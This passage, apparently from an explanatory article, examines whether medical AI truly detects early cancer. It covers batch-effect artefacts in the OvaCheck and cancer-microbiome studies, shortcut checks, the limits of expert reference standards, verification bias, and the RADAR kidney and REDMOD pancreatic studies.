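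The National Cancer Institute's *The NCI/FDA Proteomics Research Program, Its Research, and Diagnostic Tests* states that Correlogic developed OvaCheck separately from the 2002 test, using different instruments and a different way of handling samples. The flaws in the public data therefore could not show whether OvaCheck worked, and MDedge, a medical news site, reported that the company had released no data from its own validity tests. The Gray Sheet's *Correlogic's OvaCheck* reports that the company pulled back from the US launch after the FDA's demand. Correlogic later obtained European approval for a test to judge whether a pelvic mass is malignant, which is diagnosis rather than screening.

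### Microbes in tumours

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Poore, Knight and colleagues reported that most major types of cancer have their own mixture of microbes, detectable in tumours and in blood. They trained models on more than 17,000 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American collection of genetic data from patients with 33 types of cancer. Most of the models were between 95% and 100% accurate.

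Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University, whose laboratory had helped develop the software that identified the microbes, was among those who noticed that the models relied on species known only from oceans, plants or extreme environments. He told Retraction Watch (*All authors agree to retraction of Nature article*, 2024) that the most important microbe for recognising a cancer of the adrenal gland was a shrimp virus. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023), a reanalysis by Salzberg's group and others, found two major errors.

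The first error was counting human DNA as bacterial. To find microbes in a tumour, the original researchers took the DNA fragments that did not match the human genome and compared them with a database of microbial genomes. But millions of human fragments had been missed in the first step and were still in the data. Many of the bacterial genomes in the database were unfinished drafts that contained stretches of mislabelled human DNA. The remaining human fragments matched these stretches, so the software counted them as bacteria. In 156 bladder samples, the average count for *Streptococcus* was 560,000 in the original data and 36 in the reanalysis.

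The second error explains why the models were so accurate, which the inflated counts alone do not. The samples came from different places and machines, so the researchers adjusted the counts to remove batch effects, differences caused by when, where or how a laboratory handled a group of samples. The adjustment accidentally gave many cancer types their own distinctive values. For example, none of the 79 adrenal cancers contained any trace of the shrimp virus, but after the adjustment 71 of them had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low, so a model could pick out adrenal cancer from this number alone.

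Gihawi and colleagues then built a negative control from the same data. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 kinds of microbe for which every original count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the adjusted values and ran the original team's code. The resulting models had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 of the 32 had AUCs at least as high as those of the published models. Since the original counts were identical for every tumour, the adjustment must have created the signal.

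The original team used updated methods to defend its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. *Nature* sent the dispute to expert reviewers and retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. Knight said that the retraction was warranted but that the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

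Researchers still disagree about the adjustment. Austin and Korem have argued that such methods can legitimately give meaningful values to microbes with mostly zero counts. Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, accepts their theory but says it does not make the original findings valid. He challenges them to replicate one of their examples, a link between kidney cancer and a bacterium that he says lives only in a Siberian soda lake. Their argument also does not address the false bacterial counts. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples and found that the earlier figures were often more than 1,000 times too high.

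More than a dozen other studies had used the faulty data. One, by Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, claimed to predict patients' prognosis and response to drugs. They withdrew it in *Retraction Note* because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method. These problems do not rule out microbes as a sign of cancer in general. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* notes that these artefacts matter less in stool samples, which contain far more microbial DNA than tumours or blood.

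### Two detections that held up

Eye specialists cannot tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, but AI models can. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a model on photographs of about 85,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 (*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, 2021). An earlier model by Poplin and colleagues had reached 0.97. The Korot model was right on 78.6% of 252 photographs taken with a different camera at a London eye hospital. Its accuracy was 85.4% in eyes with a healthy fovea, the central part of the retina, and 69.4% in eyes with a damaged one. A Swiss team led by Munk and Kurmann obtained an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed group of hospital patients (*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, 2021).

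For one UK Biobank photograph, the person's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, and the model's answer matched the genetic sex. A single image is weak evidence, but we would expect this result if the signal were in the eye.

Radiologists likewise do not expect to see a patient's race in an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that models could predict it with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, even on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. The researchers defined race as a social category and used patients' self-reported race.

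We can trust these scores because the correct answers came from patients or official records, not from an expert's interpretation of the images. Everyone in the study had an answer, whether or not the model flagged them, which removes verification bias. Other hospitals already had the same information about their own patients, so they could repeat the test immediately. None of these advantages apply to an early tumour that no radiologist can see, because someone has to take tissue from it or wait for it to grow to confirm that it is there.

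A correct prediction does not show how the model made it. Researchers can partly explain how models predict sex from retinal photographs. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a model that used features people can measure, such as the course of the blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, and reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), researchers altered photographs so that a network would classify them as more male or female, and the male versions had thicker vessels and a more prominent disc. The rest of the signal is still unexplained, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) describes the features behind the predictions as elusive.

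It is not clear that the signal for race is in the body. Gichoya and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. A model given only age, sex, disease and build had an AUC of about 0.65, while the image models scored above 0.95. The image models could still predict race when trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. In most cases, one-ninth of the image was enough for the prediction.

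These tests do not exclude differences in how staff position patients or set the exposure. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites findings that the X-ray view contributes heavily to race prediction, and that race can be identified from an image's mix of grey levels alone. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays of White and Asian patients and concluded that the predictions rely mainly on non-biological differences. That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, because the model may not use the differences found between the two sets of images. But a heart ultrasound study, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, also gives reason for doubt. Its predictions of age and sex carried over to other hospitals, while its predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well.

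### What each check catches and misses

An impossible label, such as beer drinking, shows how high a model can score on a dataset through shortcuts alone. To be useful, the label has to vary between hospitals and scanners about as much as the disease does. Birth months, for instance, are probably spread evenly across hospitals, so a model that recognised the hospital would still score 0.5, and the dataset would wrongly appear free of shortcuts.

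Shuffling the labels is a different negative control. Researchers assign the diagnoses to patients at random, retrain the model and expect it to do no better than chance. If it does better, there is probably a leak between training and testing, such as scans of the same patient in both sets. But shuffling cannot reveal a scanner shortcut or a batch effect, because it breaks the label's link to the scanner as well as its link to the disease. In the ovarian data, shuffling would have broken the link between diagnosis and run order, so the model would have dropped to chance and the original result would have looked sound.

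In the microbe study, shuffling the labels before the adjustment might have exposed the error if, as Gihawi and colleagues suspect, the leak occurred because the adjustment used the cancer types. Shuffling them after the adjustment would have falsely reassured the researchers.

Models can recognise age and sex from an image, so they can predict disease without detecting any sign of it. *RoentMod* notes that an enlarged heart is more common in older people. A model that estimates age will therefore predict an enlarged heart better than chance. A simple check is to compare the image model with one given only age, sex and other known risk factors. If the image model does no better, the comparison gives no evidence that it detects anything more. Even if it does better, the extra signal could come from the scanner.

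Researchers can also hide the organ of interest. A model that still diagnoses lung disease after they black out the lungs is probably using something else. *Mask of Truth* used this method in 2025 and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the scores showed no such problem, but the paper warns that a model may look at the correct part of the eye and still use the wrong feature. Masking therefore misses shortcuts inside the organ. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model, have the same weakness. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the bean model's heat maps as spurious.

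Testing a model on data from hospitals and scanners not used in training exposes local shortcuts. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from, which doesn't help them diagnose patients at a new hospital. But this test misses shortcuts that work everywhere. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and *SHORTKIT-ML* lists drains among the known shortcuts for that diagnosis. A model that recognises drains could score well at every hospital while detecting only cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

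A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is also ambiguous, since a shortcut is only one possible cause. The retinal model did worse in London partly because so many of the patients there had damaged eyes.

Processing cases and controls together, in random order, prevents the kind of error that spoiled the ovarian data. It does not help if the samples already differed when they reached the laboratory, for example because clinics had stored the two groups' blood differently, or if the error comes later, as it did with the microbes. Researchers also need to publish the run order. A statement that the samples were mixed is not enough, since the 2002 paper contained one. Researchers using old scans cannot randomise the order, but they can match each cancer patient with a healthy person scanned on the same machine in the same month.

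Independent reanalysis of the raw data exposed the errors in both cancer studies, including errors that nobody had thought to test for. Reanalysis depends on the original team publishing its data, and it can be slow. The microbe paper was retracted after more than four years and over 600 citations. Reanalysis also cannot recover details that nobody recorded, such as how long each blood sample stood at room temperature, or fix diagnoses that were wrong from the start.

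Newer tools make some of these tests easier to run. *SHORTKIT-ML*, published in 2026, combines several ways of looking for shortcuts in a model's internal representation of an image. *RoentMod*, from the same year, alters chest X-rays so that researchers can change one feature and see whether the model's answer changes when it should not. These edits give more direct evidence of what a model uses than an impossible label does, but only for the features researchers think to change.

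## Comparisons with experts: who decides when the AI and the expert disagree?

A model that uses no shortcuts can still be wrong about who is ill. If a study treats an expert panel's diagnoses as correct, an AI cannot score higher than the panel, and it can even score lower than a radiologist who is less accurate than the AI.

Suppose a panel labels 1,000 scans as cancer or not cancer and gets 100 of them wrong. A perfect AI disagrees with the panel on those 100 scans, so it scores 90% when graded against the panel's labels. A radiologist also gets 100 scans wrong, but she learned from the same teachers as the panel and shares 80 of its mistakes. She disagrees with the panel on the 20 scans that only the panel gets wrong and the 20 that only she gets wrong, so she scores 96% and appears to beat the perfect AI.

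A second radiologist also gets 100 scans wrong, but his mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. By chance, the panel also gets about 10 of those scans wrong. He disagrees with the panel on the 90 or so scans that only he gets wrong and the 90 or so that only the panel gets wrong, so he scores about 82%. Both radiologists are right 90% of the time, and their scores differ by 14 points only because the first tends to make the same mistakes as the panel. An AI trained on labels from similar experts may learn to make those mistakes too.

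*Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021), an article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, recommends that researchers report "agreement" instead of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity when they have neither a widely accepted gold standard nor a substitute that closely tracks patients' outcomes.

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis requires abnormal plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the bone marrow, but experienced specialists disagree about which cells count. In a sample of 500 cells, one specialist might count 48, which is below the threshold, and another 52, which is above it. An AI could match either specialist's labels perfectly, and it would then disagree with the other about whether the patient meets the threshold.

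### Larger panels and combined tests

Adding experts to a panel removes some mistakes. If each radiologist has an 80% chance of reading a scan correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time and a majority vote of nine 98%.

Suppose a tumour is so faint that each radiologist has only a 20% chance of noticing it. If scans are labelled by majority vote, a panel of three would find the tumour 10% of the time and a panel of nine only 2%. Larger panels therefore make the labels worse for the faint tumours that claims of superhuman detection are about. Researchers could instead count a scan as positive if any of the nine radiologists flags it, which would catch the tumour 87% of the time. But if each radiologist also wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans, this rule would label 37% of healthy scans as cancer.

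A majority vote also hides how close the vote was. Gitau suggests soft labels, which record the doubt. For example, a cell might be labelled 70% likely to be a plasma cell. Soft labels stop researchers from treating a borderline case as a certain one, but they don't show whether the majority was right.

Tissue samples do not rely on the image, but a needle can miss a small tumour, and doctors cannot justify sampling everyone whose scan looks normal. Follow-up can cover everyone, but researchers have to choose when to stop. After one year, many slow-growing tumours will not have caused symptoms, so the AI's correct flags on them will look like false alarms. After ten years, some cancers will have started after the scan, so a flag on an organ that was healthy at the time may look like a correct detection.

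A composite reference standard combines several methods, and often counts a person as having the disease if any of them is positive. This rule finds more true cases, but it also accumulates false positives from every method. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and researchers combine three methods that each have a specificity of 98%. If the methods err independently, the composite standard will wrongly classify about 58 healthy people as ill, nearly six times the number who have the disease.

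Latent-class models don't need a reference standard. They treat each person's true condition as unknown and estimate it from how several tests agree. Three tests have eight possible combinations of results, and the shares of people with each combination provide seven independent numbers. That is just enough to estimate the prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Two tests provide only three numbers for five unknowns, so researchers have to make assumptions about the rest.

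The usual version of the model also assumes that the tests err independently among people with the same true condition, but two radiologists looking at the same scan often miss the same things. If both miss the same faint tumours and an AI finds them, the model will tend to count the AI's discoveries as false positives.

### Re-examining only the disagreements

Checking everyone again is expensive, so researchers often send an arbiter only the discordant cases, those that the AI and the experts judge differently. This favours the AI, because its score rises when the arbiter sides with it and the label changes, but stays the same when the arbiter sides with the experts and the label is kept.

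Suppose an AI agrees with a panel on 900 of 1,000 scans, and the arbiter settles the other 100 by tossing a coin. About 50 labels will change in the AI's favour, and its score will rise from 90% to 95%. Nobody will recheck the scans that the AI and the panel both got wrong.

If an accurate and independent arbiter checks only the cases where the AI and the experts disagree, researchers can still work out how many more cancers the AI found than the experts did. A cancer that both flag adds one to each total, so the difference between the totals depends only on the cancers that one found and the other missed. To estimate the AI's sensitivity, researchers also need to check a random sample of the cases where the AI and the experts agreed.

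### Labels made with an AI's help

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of experts can change a result. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays from the collection used in the beer experiment. Each student did this once alone and once with an AI's help, 28 days apart. The researchers chose the images so that the AI would be right on 70% of them, according to the collection's labels.

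Judged by the collection's labels, the AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. An independent panel of a radiologist and two trainees then graded 23 of the 50 X-rays as doubtful, between normal and arthritic. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The students' original gain had come mostly from the 23 doubtful images, where the AI had moved their answers towards the collection's labels. The researchers also scored all 50 images with the doubtful ones counted either all as normal or all as arthritic, and found no significant benefit either way.

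The panel was not clearly more reliable than the collection. Before discussing the images, its members agreed only slightly more than expected by chance on the full grading scale. The study therefore shows that the result depends on which experts supply the labels, but it does not show which experts were right.

The AI was trained on the collection's labels, but in this experiment it did not clearly repeat their mistakes. The panel found arthritis in five knees that the collection had labelled normal. The AI had flagged three of them, which counted as errors when judged against the collection's labels. But the researchers had selected the images to give a fixed balance of AI errors, so the experiment cannot show how often AIs copy mistakes in their training labels.

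Seeing the AI's answer led the students to change 243 of their 2,550 answers. This would matter if researchers graded an AI against such answers, which Baltay and colleagues did not do. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 scans and a radiologist working alone is right on 90. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 26 scans, so the AI scores 74% against her labels. If she instead sees the AI's answers first and adopts its answer in half of the disagreements, the AI scores 87%, although it is no more accurate, and the accuracy of her labels falls from 90% to 85%.

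Radiologists may defer to the AI less often than students do. But hospitals increasingly use AI to help read scans, so researchers who take labels from those hospitals' reports may be grading an AI partly against its own answers, or those of a similar system. A simple precaution is to record the experts' opinions before showing them the AI's answer. Baltay and colleagues did this, and the students' first answers in the AI session were exactly as accurate, by the collection's labels, as their answers without the AI.

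### What pathologists can and cannot settle

When radiologists and an AI disagree about a lump, a pathologist can examine the tissue. In 2019 two American doctors, Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that even the pathologist's diagnosis is not a gold standard for early cancer. According to a summary of their argument in the magazine *Cancer World*, developers train AI on slides that pathologists have labelled as cancer or not cancer, but there is no single right answer to what counts as cancer. Some abnormal cells meet the pathologists' definition but would never cause symptoms or death.

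Pathologists label cells by how they look, so even an AI that learns the labels perfectly will not learn what the cells will do, which is what patients care about. Adamson and Welch also expected AI to make reading slides faster and cheaper, which would encourage doctors to order more biopsies and so increase overdiagnosis. Adamson (2021), in *AI Could Aid Cancer Diagnosis, but Caution Is Needed*, warned again that machine learning may find malignancies that would never harm the patient.

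They proposed having a diverse panel of pathologists label each slide and training the AI on three categories: everyone agrees that it is cancer, everyone agrees that it is not, and the panel disagrees. Pathologists would look more closely at lesions in the third category, and cancer doctors might choose to watch them instead of operating.

This would stop an AI from presenting a disputed case as a definite cancer. It would help less with overdiagnosis, because disagreement about how a lesion looks is different from doubt about whether it will cause harm. For example, a panel could agree unanimously that an 85-year-old man has prostate cancer, even though the cancer is small and will never trouble him, or split over a skin lesion that later kills the patient.

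Developers can rely less on expert judgement by training and testing AI on what later happened to patients. If the tumours an AI predicts will spread do spread more often than others, its success does not depend on how pathologists classify them. Testing against outcomes can therefore reveal a signal that no expert has recognised.

Patients' outcomes can only partly replace expert judgement, because doctors treat most of the cancers they find, so researchers can't see how those tumours would have developed untreated. Some men with prostate cancer choose monitoring over immediate treatment, which lets researchers see how their tumours develop, but doctors usually recommend this only for tumours that already look low-risk. An AI trained on these men's outcomes would learn little about the tumours that doctors were quickest to remove. Outcomes also take years to observe, and by then treatment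 may have changed.

### The people nobody checks

Even an excellent reference standard gives misleading results if doctors apply it mainly to people the AI flags. This is called verification bias, and researchers can correct for it if they have the right data.

Suppose an AI reads scans from 1,000 people and flags 100. Doctors check all 100 with a thorough test and find cancer in 40. They also check a random 90 of the 900 unflagged people and find cancer in 2.

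| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 900 |
| Checked | 100 | 90 |
| Cancers found | 40 | 2 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 40 | 20 |

If researchers count only the people whom doctors checked, the AI appears to have a sensitivity of 95% (it found 40 of 42 cancers) and a specificity of only 59% (it flagged 60 of 148 healthy people). Both figures are wrong, because doctors checked every flagged person but only a tenth of the others.

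Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It uses the checked people to estimate how common the disease is in each group, then applies that estimate to the whole group. Here each cancer in the unflagged sample stands for ten, so the AI probably missed 20:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{40}{40 + \frac{2}{90}\times 900} = \frac{40}{60} = 67\%$$

There are then 940 healthy people, and the AI did not flag 880 of them, so its specificity is 94%. The correction lowered sensitivity by 29 percentage points and raised specificity by 34.

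The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the two cancers found in the sample. If the doctors had found one, the estimate would have been 80%, and if they had found four, 50%. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 94%.

The method also assumes that, within each group, the people doctors check resemble the people they don't. Random selection ensures this on average. If doctors had instead checked the 90 unflagged people with the most worrying symptoms, they would probably have found more cancers, and multiplying that number by ten would have made the AI look worse than it was.

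### The RADAR kidney study

RADAR is an AI from the University of Cambridge that looks for kidney cancer on low-dose CT scans taken without contrast dye. In a study published in December 2026, its developers tested it on 3,999 scans from the Yorkshire Kidney Screening Trial, which offered an extra abdominal scan to current and former smokers attending lung screening. *Cambridge AI Detects All 13 Kidney Cancers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that RADAR flagged all 13 confirmed kidney cancers, all 5 benign kidney tumours, and 4 of 8 other lesions that needed further assessment. It also flagged a 2.3 cm kidney mass that the original trial had missed.

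The specificity was 93.4%, so the false-positive rate was 6.6%. In this group that means about 260 false alarms, or 20 for every confirmed cancer. The positive predictive value for cancer was therefore about 5%.

Thirteen cancers are too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely. A detector that finds 75% of cancers would still find all 13 about 2.4% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 75% to 100%. An earlier system from the same group found only 61.9% of small kidney cancers, with a specificity of 92.7% (McGough, Buddenkotte and colleagues, 2023, *Automated Small Kidney Cancer Detection in Non-Contrast Computed Tomography*). The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different scans, but RADAR's sensitivity could be well below 100% and still be a clear improvement.

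The interval also depends on the 13 diagnoses being all the cancers there were. The four lesions that RADAR missed were all 18 mm or smaller, and doctors had not established what they were. If all four are cancers and the four it flagged are not, its sensitivity falls to 13 out of 17, or 76%.

The 2.3 cm mass is the study's best evidence that RADAR can find something that experts miss. But it shows only that a radiologist overlooked the mass during the trial, and another radiologist might have seen it. The trial's radiologists presumably found the four small lesions that RADAR missed. RADAR's results suggest that it could be a useful second reader, but they do not show that it is better than the radiologists.

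The people whose scans looked normal are a larger source of uncertainty. *The Yorkshire Kidney Screening Trial (YKST)* (Usher-Smith, Godoy and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan for checking them. Participants with a normal scan received a letter saying they needed no further action. A different radiologist was to reread a random tenth of the normal scans. After six months, the researchers would review medical notes only for people with abnormal findings.

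People whose scans looked suspicious had very different checks. The University of Cambridge's *Combining kidney and lung cancer screening helps identify tumours before symptoms develop* describes a woman from Otley whose scan showed a tumour about 2.5 cm across. A biopsy confirmed cancer, and she had treatment. A woman with a similar cancer whose scan neither the radiologist nor RADAR flagged would have received the letter, and the study would have counted her as healthy and RADAR's result as correct.

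*Abdominal noncontrast Computed Tomography scanning to screen for kidney cancer* (Stewart, Godoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,586 participants had normal scans, so the second radiologist would have reread about 259. Even if that radiologist found no cancers, up to 1.2% of the normal scans, or about 30, could still contain one. The second reading is also another human opinion of the same image. The standard test for a kidney mass is a CT scan with contrast dye, which costs more and exposes people to more radiation.

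The expected number of cancers does not settle whether any were missed. Stewart and colleagues counted ten confirmed kidney cancers after six months, and doctors may have confirmed the other three later. Before the trial, Usher-Smith and colleagues estimated that scans would show signs of kidney cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 eligible people, which would be 20 in this group. They also cited an estimate of about 2 per 1,000 for middle-aged British adults in general, which would be 8. If all thirteen were cancers, the first estimate would allow for seven undiscovered cases and the second for none.

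Giving contrast scans to a random tenth of the people whom RADAR did not flag would allow a Begg–Greenes correction, but the corrected estimate would be unreliable with so few cancers. Suppose four of the roughly 3,700 unflagged people had cancer, so that RADAR's true sensitivity was 76%. About two-thirds of the time, the sample would include none of the four, and the corrected sensitivity would be 100%. If the sample included one, the correction would count it as ten, and the corrected sensitivity would be 57%.

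Following everyone would be more informative. The trial plan includes recording kidney cancers, their stage and any deaths between 20 and 120 months after the scan. For the last participants, scanned in October 2022, this period ends in October 2032. Among people whose scans were read as normal, cancers diagnosed in the first few years are the most likely to have been present at the scan and missed. Researchers can run RADAR on the original scans to see whether it flags them.

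## Scans taken before diagnosis: can an AI see a disease years early?

Starting from diagnoses and working backwards is a quicker way to learn whether an AI's flags are right than following thousands of people for ten years. Researchers find people who already have the disease, look for scans taken months or years before the diagnosis, and keep the ones that radiologists read as normal at the time. They mix these with scans from people who stayed free of the disease and test whether an AI can tell the two groups apart.

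This pre-diagnostic design scores the AI against what later happened to each patient, so the AI can outscore the experts. Finding harmless disease adds little to the AI's score, since every case counted as cancer was eventually diagnosed. But the design cannot show how much harmless disease the AI would find in practice, because someone with an undiagnosed dormant tumour counts as a healthy control.

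### REDMOD

The developers of REDMOD, the Mayo Clinic's pancreatic cancer AI, tested it this way and published the results in the journal *Gut* in April 2026. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* describes how it works. Software outlines the pancreas on a CT scan and calculates 968 measurements of its texture and brightness, a technique called radiomics. The developers kept 40 of these measurements, which a combination of statistical models turns into a risk score.

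*Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* (Hall, 2026) describes REDMOD, an AI model trained on scans from 156 people who later developed pancreatic cancer and 813 controls. It was tested on scans from another 63 such patients and 430 controls. The patients' scans were taken 3 to 36 months before diagnosis, and the controls stayed free of the cancer for at least three years. REDMOD's AUC was 0.82. Two radiologists read the same test scans, and Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* gives their average specificity.

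| | REDMOD | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Sensitivity more than two years before diagnosis | 68% | 23% |
| Specificity | 81.1% | 92.2% |

REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 cancers, and the researchers report a 95% confidence interval of 60.0% to 78.7% for its sensitivity. Their interval for the AUC, 0.81 to 0.83, looks much too narrow. A standard formula gives roughly 0.75 to 0.89 for this many cases and controls.

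The result for scans taken more than two years before diagnosis is based on very few people. BMJ Group, which publishes *Gut*, reports that 56 of the 219 pre-diagnostic scans in the whole collection were taken that early. If the test set had the same share, it contained about 16 such scans, and REDMOD flagged about 11 of them. The confidence interval for 11 out of 16 runs from 44% to 86%. GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reports that the researchers advised caution about these small groups.

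### The comparison with radiologists

REDMOD flagged 19% of the healthy controls, while the radiologists flagged 8%. Some of REDMOD's advantage in sensitivity therefore comes from flagging more scans overall. If the radiologists flagged additional scans at random until they matched REDMOD's false-positive rate, their sensitivity would rise from 39% to 46%. It would rise further if they chose the most suspicious of the remaining scans instead.

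A fairer comparison would raise REDMOD's cut-off until its specificity matched the radiologists' 92.2%. If we assume that the risk scores follow bell curves with the same spread in cases and controls, we can estimate its sensitivity at that cut-off as about 45% from its AUC, or about 53% from its reported sensitivity and specificity. REDMOD would still be ahead of the radiologists, but by 6 to 14 percentage points (four to nine of the 63 patients) instead of 34.

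The choice of cases also favours the AI. The study included only scans that radiologists had already read as negative, so it left out every tumour they had spotted the first time. In a hypothetical example, 100 people have early cancer, and radiologists spot 40 of the tumours at the first reading. Of the other 60, REDMOD flags 44 and radiologists rereading the scans flag 23, so REDMOD appears nearly twice as good. But if REDMOD would have flagged only 20 of the first 40, it would have found 64 tumours in total and the radiologists 63.

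This is a serious problem for the claim that REDMOD is better than a radiologist, but less of one if hospitals use it alongside radiologists, because the question is then how many more cancers radiologists find with its help. Two readers are also too few to represent the profession, and Hall notes that these two had only three years of experience after residency.

### Why did the score fall from 0.98 to 0.82?

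The same group had reported a much higher score for an earlier model. *Radiomics-based Machine-learning Models Can Detect Pancreatic Cancer on Prediagnostic Computed Tomography Scans* (Mukherjee, Patra and colleagues, 2022) reported an AUC of 0.98, with a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 90.3%, on a test set of 45 cases and 83 controls. *Automated Artificial Intelligence Model Trained on a Large Data Set* (Korfiatis, Suman and colleagues, 2023) reported an AUC of 0.91 for the next model, trained only on scans with diagnosed cancer and tested on 100 pre-diagnostic scans and 134 controls.

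Cases made up 35% of the test set in 2022 and 13% in 2026. This drop would lower the positive predictive value but not the AUC, which compares one case with one control at a time, so something else must have caused the difference in AUC.

The 2022 model seems to have benefited from something that did not help human readers. The two radiologists in 2022 had an average sensitivity of 32% and an average specificity of 87%, based on figures in Ridley's *CT radiomics, AI can yield early detection of pancreatic cancer*. Both averages were slightly higher in 2026, although the readers may have been different people. The newer test may have been harder, but that should have lowered the radiologists' scores too. The 2022 controls all had a normal pancreas, and people with scarring or inflammation would be more difficult to tell from people with early cancer.

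The fall may have been due to a leak between training and testing. Khan and colleagues warn that scores come out too high when researchers use all their data to choose features before setting some aside for testing. Mukherjee and colleagues describe selecting 34 of 88 features before they describe dividing their scans. If they worked in that order, they used the test scans to help choose the features. This kind of leak inflates scores most when there are far more features than patients, so with 88 features and 420 scans it is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

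Another possible explanation is that the models rely on differences between scanners rather than signs of cancer. Radiomic measurements change with slice thickness and the software that reconstructs the image. A random split puts scans from the same hospitals into both the training and test sets, so this shortcut would work equally well on both. The 2022 model's specificity of 96.2% on 80 scans from a public collection is some evidence against a crude shortcut. REDMOD's specificity on the same collection was 87.5%. But all 80 people were healthy, so neither result tests whether the model can recognise cancer at a new hospital.

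The lower AUC is the better guide to what such a model can do, because it comes from more cases and about five times as many controls. The three studies are also not independent confirmations of one another. REDMOD and the 2023 model may share many patients, since the median time to diagnosis is 475 days for both.

### Early cancer or a sign of risk?

REDMOD's developers describe what it detects as stage 0 cancer, the earliest stage. But nobody took tissue samples when these scans were made, and a later diagnosis does not establish that the person already had cancer then. REDMOD might instead be detecting something that makes cancer more likely, such as long-standing damage to the pancreas.

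A growing tumour should become easier to detect as diagnosis approaches. REDMOD's sensitivity was 75% at 3 to 12 months before diagnosis, 75% at 12 to 24 months and 68% beyond that. Sensitivity would stay nearly flat like this if REDMOD were detecting a lasting risk factor instead, although there are too few cases to rule out a real trend.

The developers also note that REDMOD gave the same answer on 90% to 92% of repeat scans taken months apart. This is good evidence that its score is not random noise. It does not help show whether REDMOD is detecting cancer or a risk factor such as old scarring, which would also look the same months later.

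Age may explain part of the result. The researchers matched cases and controls by age, sex and scan date, yet BMJ Group gives an average age of 69 for the cases and 64 for the controls. If ages in both groups had a standard deviation of 11 years, a model using only age would reach an AUC of about 0.63. That is well below 0.82, so age could not explain the whole result. Comparing REDMOD with a simple model that uses age, sex and diabetes would show how much the image adds.

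Another research group has predicted pancreatic cancer from much older scans. *Predicting Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Occurrence Up to 10 Years in Advance* reports that measurements of the main pancreatic duct improved predictions over several time frames. Ajit Goenka, the radiologist who led the REDMOD work, told Live Science that the cancer starts developing 10 to 15 years before diagnosis, so a signal in scans this old could come from the disease itself. But the further ahead a model predicts, the more likely it is that some of the people it flags have no tumour yet.

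A risk marker could still be useful for choosing whom to monitor, but it would not justify the same treatment as a tumour, and there would be nothing to remove surgically.

### What a doctor could do with a flag

In the test set, REDMOD correctly flagged 46 people and wrongly flagged about 81, so its positive predictive value was 36%. In a group of 10,000 people where 1 in 100 has cancer, REDMOD would flag 73 of the 100 with cancer and about 1,870 of the 9,900 without it, so the value would fall to 3.8%. At a prevalence of 5%, which would be very high even for a carefully chosen group, 17% of the flags would be right.

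At a prevalence of 1%, a flag from the radiologists would be right 4.8% of the time, slightly more often than a flag from REDMOD, because the radiologists' higher specificity outweighs REDMOD's higher sensitivity.

A flagged patient has no visible mass, so the doctor does not know where to aim a biopsy needle. REDMOD cannot show where, because it scores the pancreas as a whole. Its developers could not train it to locate tumours because the training scans had no visible ones to mark. Removing the pancreas would be indefensible, since about 96% of flagged people do not have cancer.

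Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that a flag could lead to closer monitoring, molecular imaging, or endoscopic ultrasound. In endoscopic ultrasound, a doctor passes a probe down the patient's throat and can take tissue through the stomach wall. If the ultrasound finds nothing, the patient may be healthy or may have a tumour too small to see. Goenka acknowledged that there is no agreed procedure for resolving these cases. Mammography has one, which is part of why health services can tolerate its false alarms.

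### AI and visible tumours

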